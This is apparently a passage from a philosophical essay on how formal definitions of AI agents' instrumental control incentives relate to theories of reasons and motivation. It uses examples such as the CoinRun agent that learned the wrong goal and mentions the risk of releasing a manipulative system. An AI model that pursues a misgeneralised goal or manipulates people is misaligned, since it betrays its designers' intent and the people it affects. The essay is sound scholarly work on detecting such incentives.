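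The difficulty therefore comes from having more than one good route to the goal, even if the routes aren't equally good. A definition based only on optimal policies can miss variables that a slightly worse policy would exploit. Designers could instead ask whether *some* nearly optimal policy depends on a variable. This test would identify temptation as a risk, but also many variables that the trained system never uses.

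Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Carnap once wrote that it is much less serious for a proposed definition to be too narrow than too wide, though Brun denies that this is a general rule. In safety work the opposite often seems true. A false alarm takes up some of the designers' time, while a missed incentive may let them release a manipulative system. The graphical criterion suits safety work well because it picks out every variable that could carry an incentive in some model with the same graph.

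The noisy worker is also a weaker counterexample if the definition is meant for screening. The worker doesn't work in order to make noise, but noise does carry an incentive. Ward and colleagues describe such incentives as showing whether an optimal policy would "benefit (or suffer)" from control over a variable, so they include unwanted effects deliberately. Still, a test that flagged every variable would be useless, even though it would never miss a danger. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* criticises the earlier definition of an intervention incentive for a similar fault, that of overstating the incentives that shape an agent's policy.

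Similar questions arise for measures of goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. On MacDermott and colleagues' measure, the mouse would presumably score zero for pursuing the black hole, even if it wants to end up there. This is a counterexample if the score is meant to reveal what the mouse wants, but zero is the correct score if it measures the evidence its behaviour provides.

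### From having a reason to acting on it

Suppose a definition did identify everything an agent had reason to do. We still couldn't predict its behaviour without several further premises.

We would need to know that the agent has the goal we attribute to it. Levine warns that a system trained on a reward may not adopt that reward as its goal, especially when it later faces different conditions. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin is an example.

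The agent would also need accurate information. Levine imagines a pizza delivery drone whose map mislabels a highway as the delivery address. The drone puts the pizza down in traffic, even though it has no objective reason to do so.

The reason must also not be outweighed or too weak to act on. Alice gives to charity for three benefits, none of which would be enough alone. If the tax deduction were the only benefit, she would have some reason to give but would keep her money.

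Finally, the agent must do what it has most reason to do. Levine gives some grounds for expecting this of AI systems. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that any agent whose preferences satisfy four conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. One condition rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. An agent with such preferences would pay to trade its way around the circle and end up poorer, so competition may remove agents like this. But exact maximisation can require enormous computation, so real systems have to take shortcuts.

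The definition of an instrumental control incentive already contains several of these premises. It assumes an optimal policy, the utility function combines everything the agent cares about, and the arrows into the decision show what the agent knows. If the model is accurate, we can therefore infer more about behaviour from an incentive than from a reason. On Elson's account of promotion, someone who wants to double her money has a reason to give half of it away, because giving it all away would be worse, but nobody would predict that she will. Making a technical definition agree more closely with judgments about reasons could make its predictions worse.

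Inferring reasons from behaviour is no easier. In Levine's example, an agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden condition determines which one works. An experimenter varies the probability α that the condition favours treatment A, and notes when the agent switches from B to A. At that point the two treatments must be equally good in the agent's view:

α × (A's estimated success rate) × (value of success with A) = (1 − α) × (B's estimated success rate) × (value of success with B)

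Suppose the agent switches at α = ¼. If it values every cure equally, it must think A is three times as effective as B when the condition is right. Or it could think the treatments are equally effective and value a cure by A three times as much as a cure by B. Levine notes that without further assumptions, nobody can recover both an agent's goal and its model of the world from behaviour alone.

### Incentives and motivation

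Incentives concern what agents will do, so perhaps we should compare them with motivation instead of promotion. Motivationalists such as Goldman hold that a reason must be able to motivate a rational agent. Requiring an incentive to exist under every optimal policy looks like a similar idealisation.

The comparison fails in the case of Nate, whose surprise party would be ruined if he learned about it. If the model represents the world as it is, going home is his optimal policy and the surprise has an instrumental control incentive, which is consistent with Schroeder's view that he has a reason to go. If the model instead represents Nate's beliefs, and he is sure there is no party, there is no such incentive.

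The formalism also has trouble representing why Nate can't act on the fact. Telling him about the party would mean adding an arrow from the party to his decision. In these models, such an arrow never lowers the best expected utility an agent can achieve, because the agent can ignore what it observes. To represent that telling Nate spoils the surprise, we would have to add a variable for what he knows.

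Training makes the connection with promotion closer. If a system in Nate's position repeatedly received a high reward for going home, it could learn to go home without ever representing the party. The party would then help explain the system's behaviour through its effect on reward, even though the system was unaware of it. For such a system, what actually raises the reward may matter more than what would motivate an informed and rational agent.

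The noisy worker fits neither comparison, because the noise doesn't promote the worker's goal and being aware of it wouldn't move the worker to work. Ward and colleagues' definition is closer to motivation, because it excludes the noise and, in its subjective form, depends on the agent's own beliefs about the world.

All of this assumes that an AI system can be motivated or have reasons. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines beliefs as representations of how things are, and desires as representations of a target state or rankings of possible states. It argues that there is good reason to think many AI systems have both by these definitions. A critic might reply that this is just a useful way to talk about machines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) gives Dennett's example of a chess program, where saying that it "wants" to protect its queen is much more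 practical than describing its circuits.

If AI systems really have desires, Humeans can apply their theory of reasons to them just as they can to Ronnie, and a definition of what serves the systems' goals could be wrong about their reasons. But if we talk about their desires only to predict their behaviour, a strange verdict about what Debbie's artificial counterpart has "reason" to do matters only when it leads to a wrong prediction.
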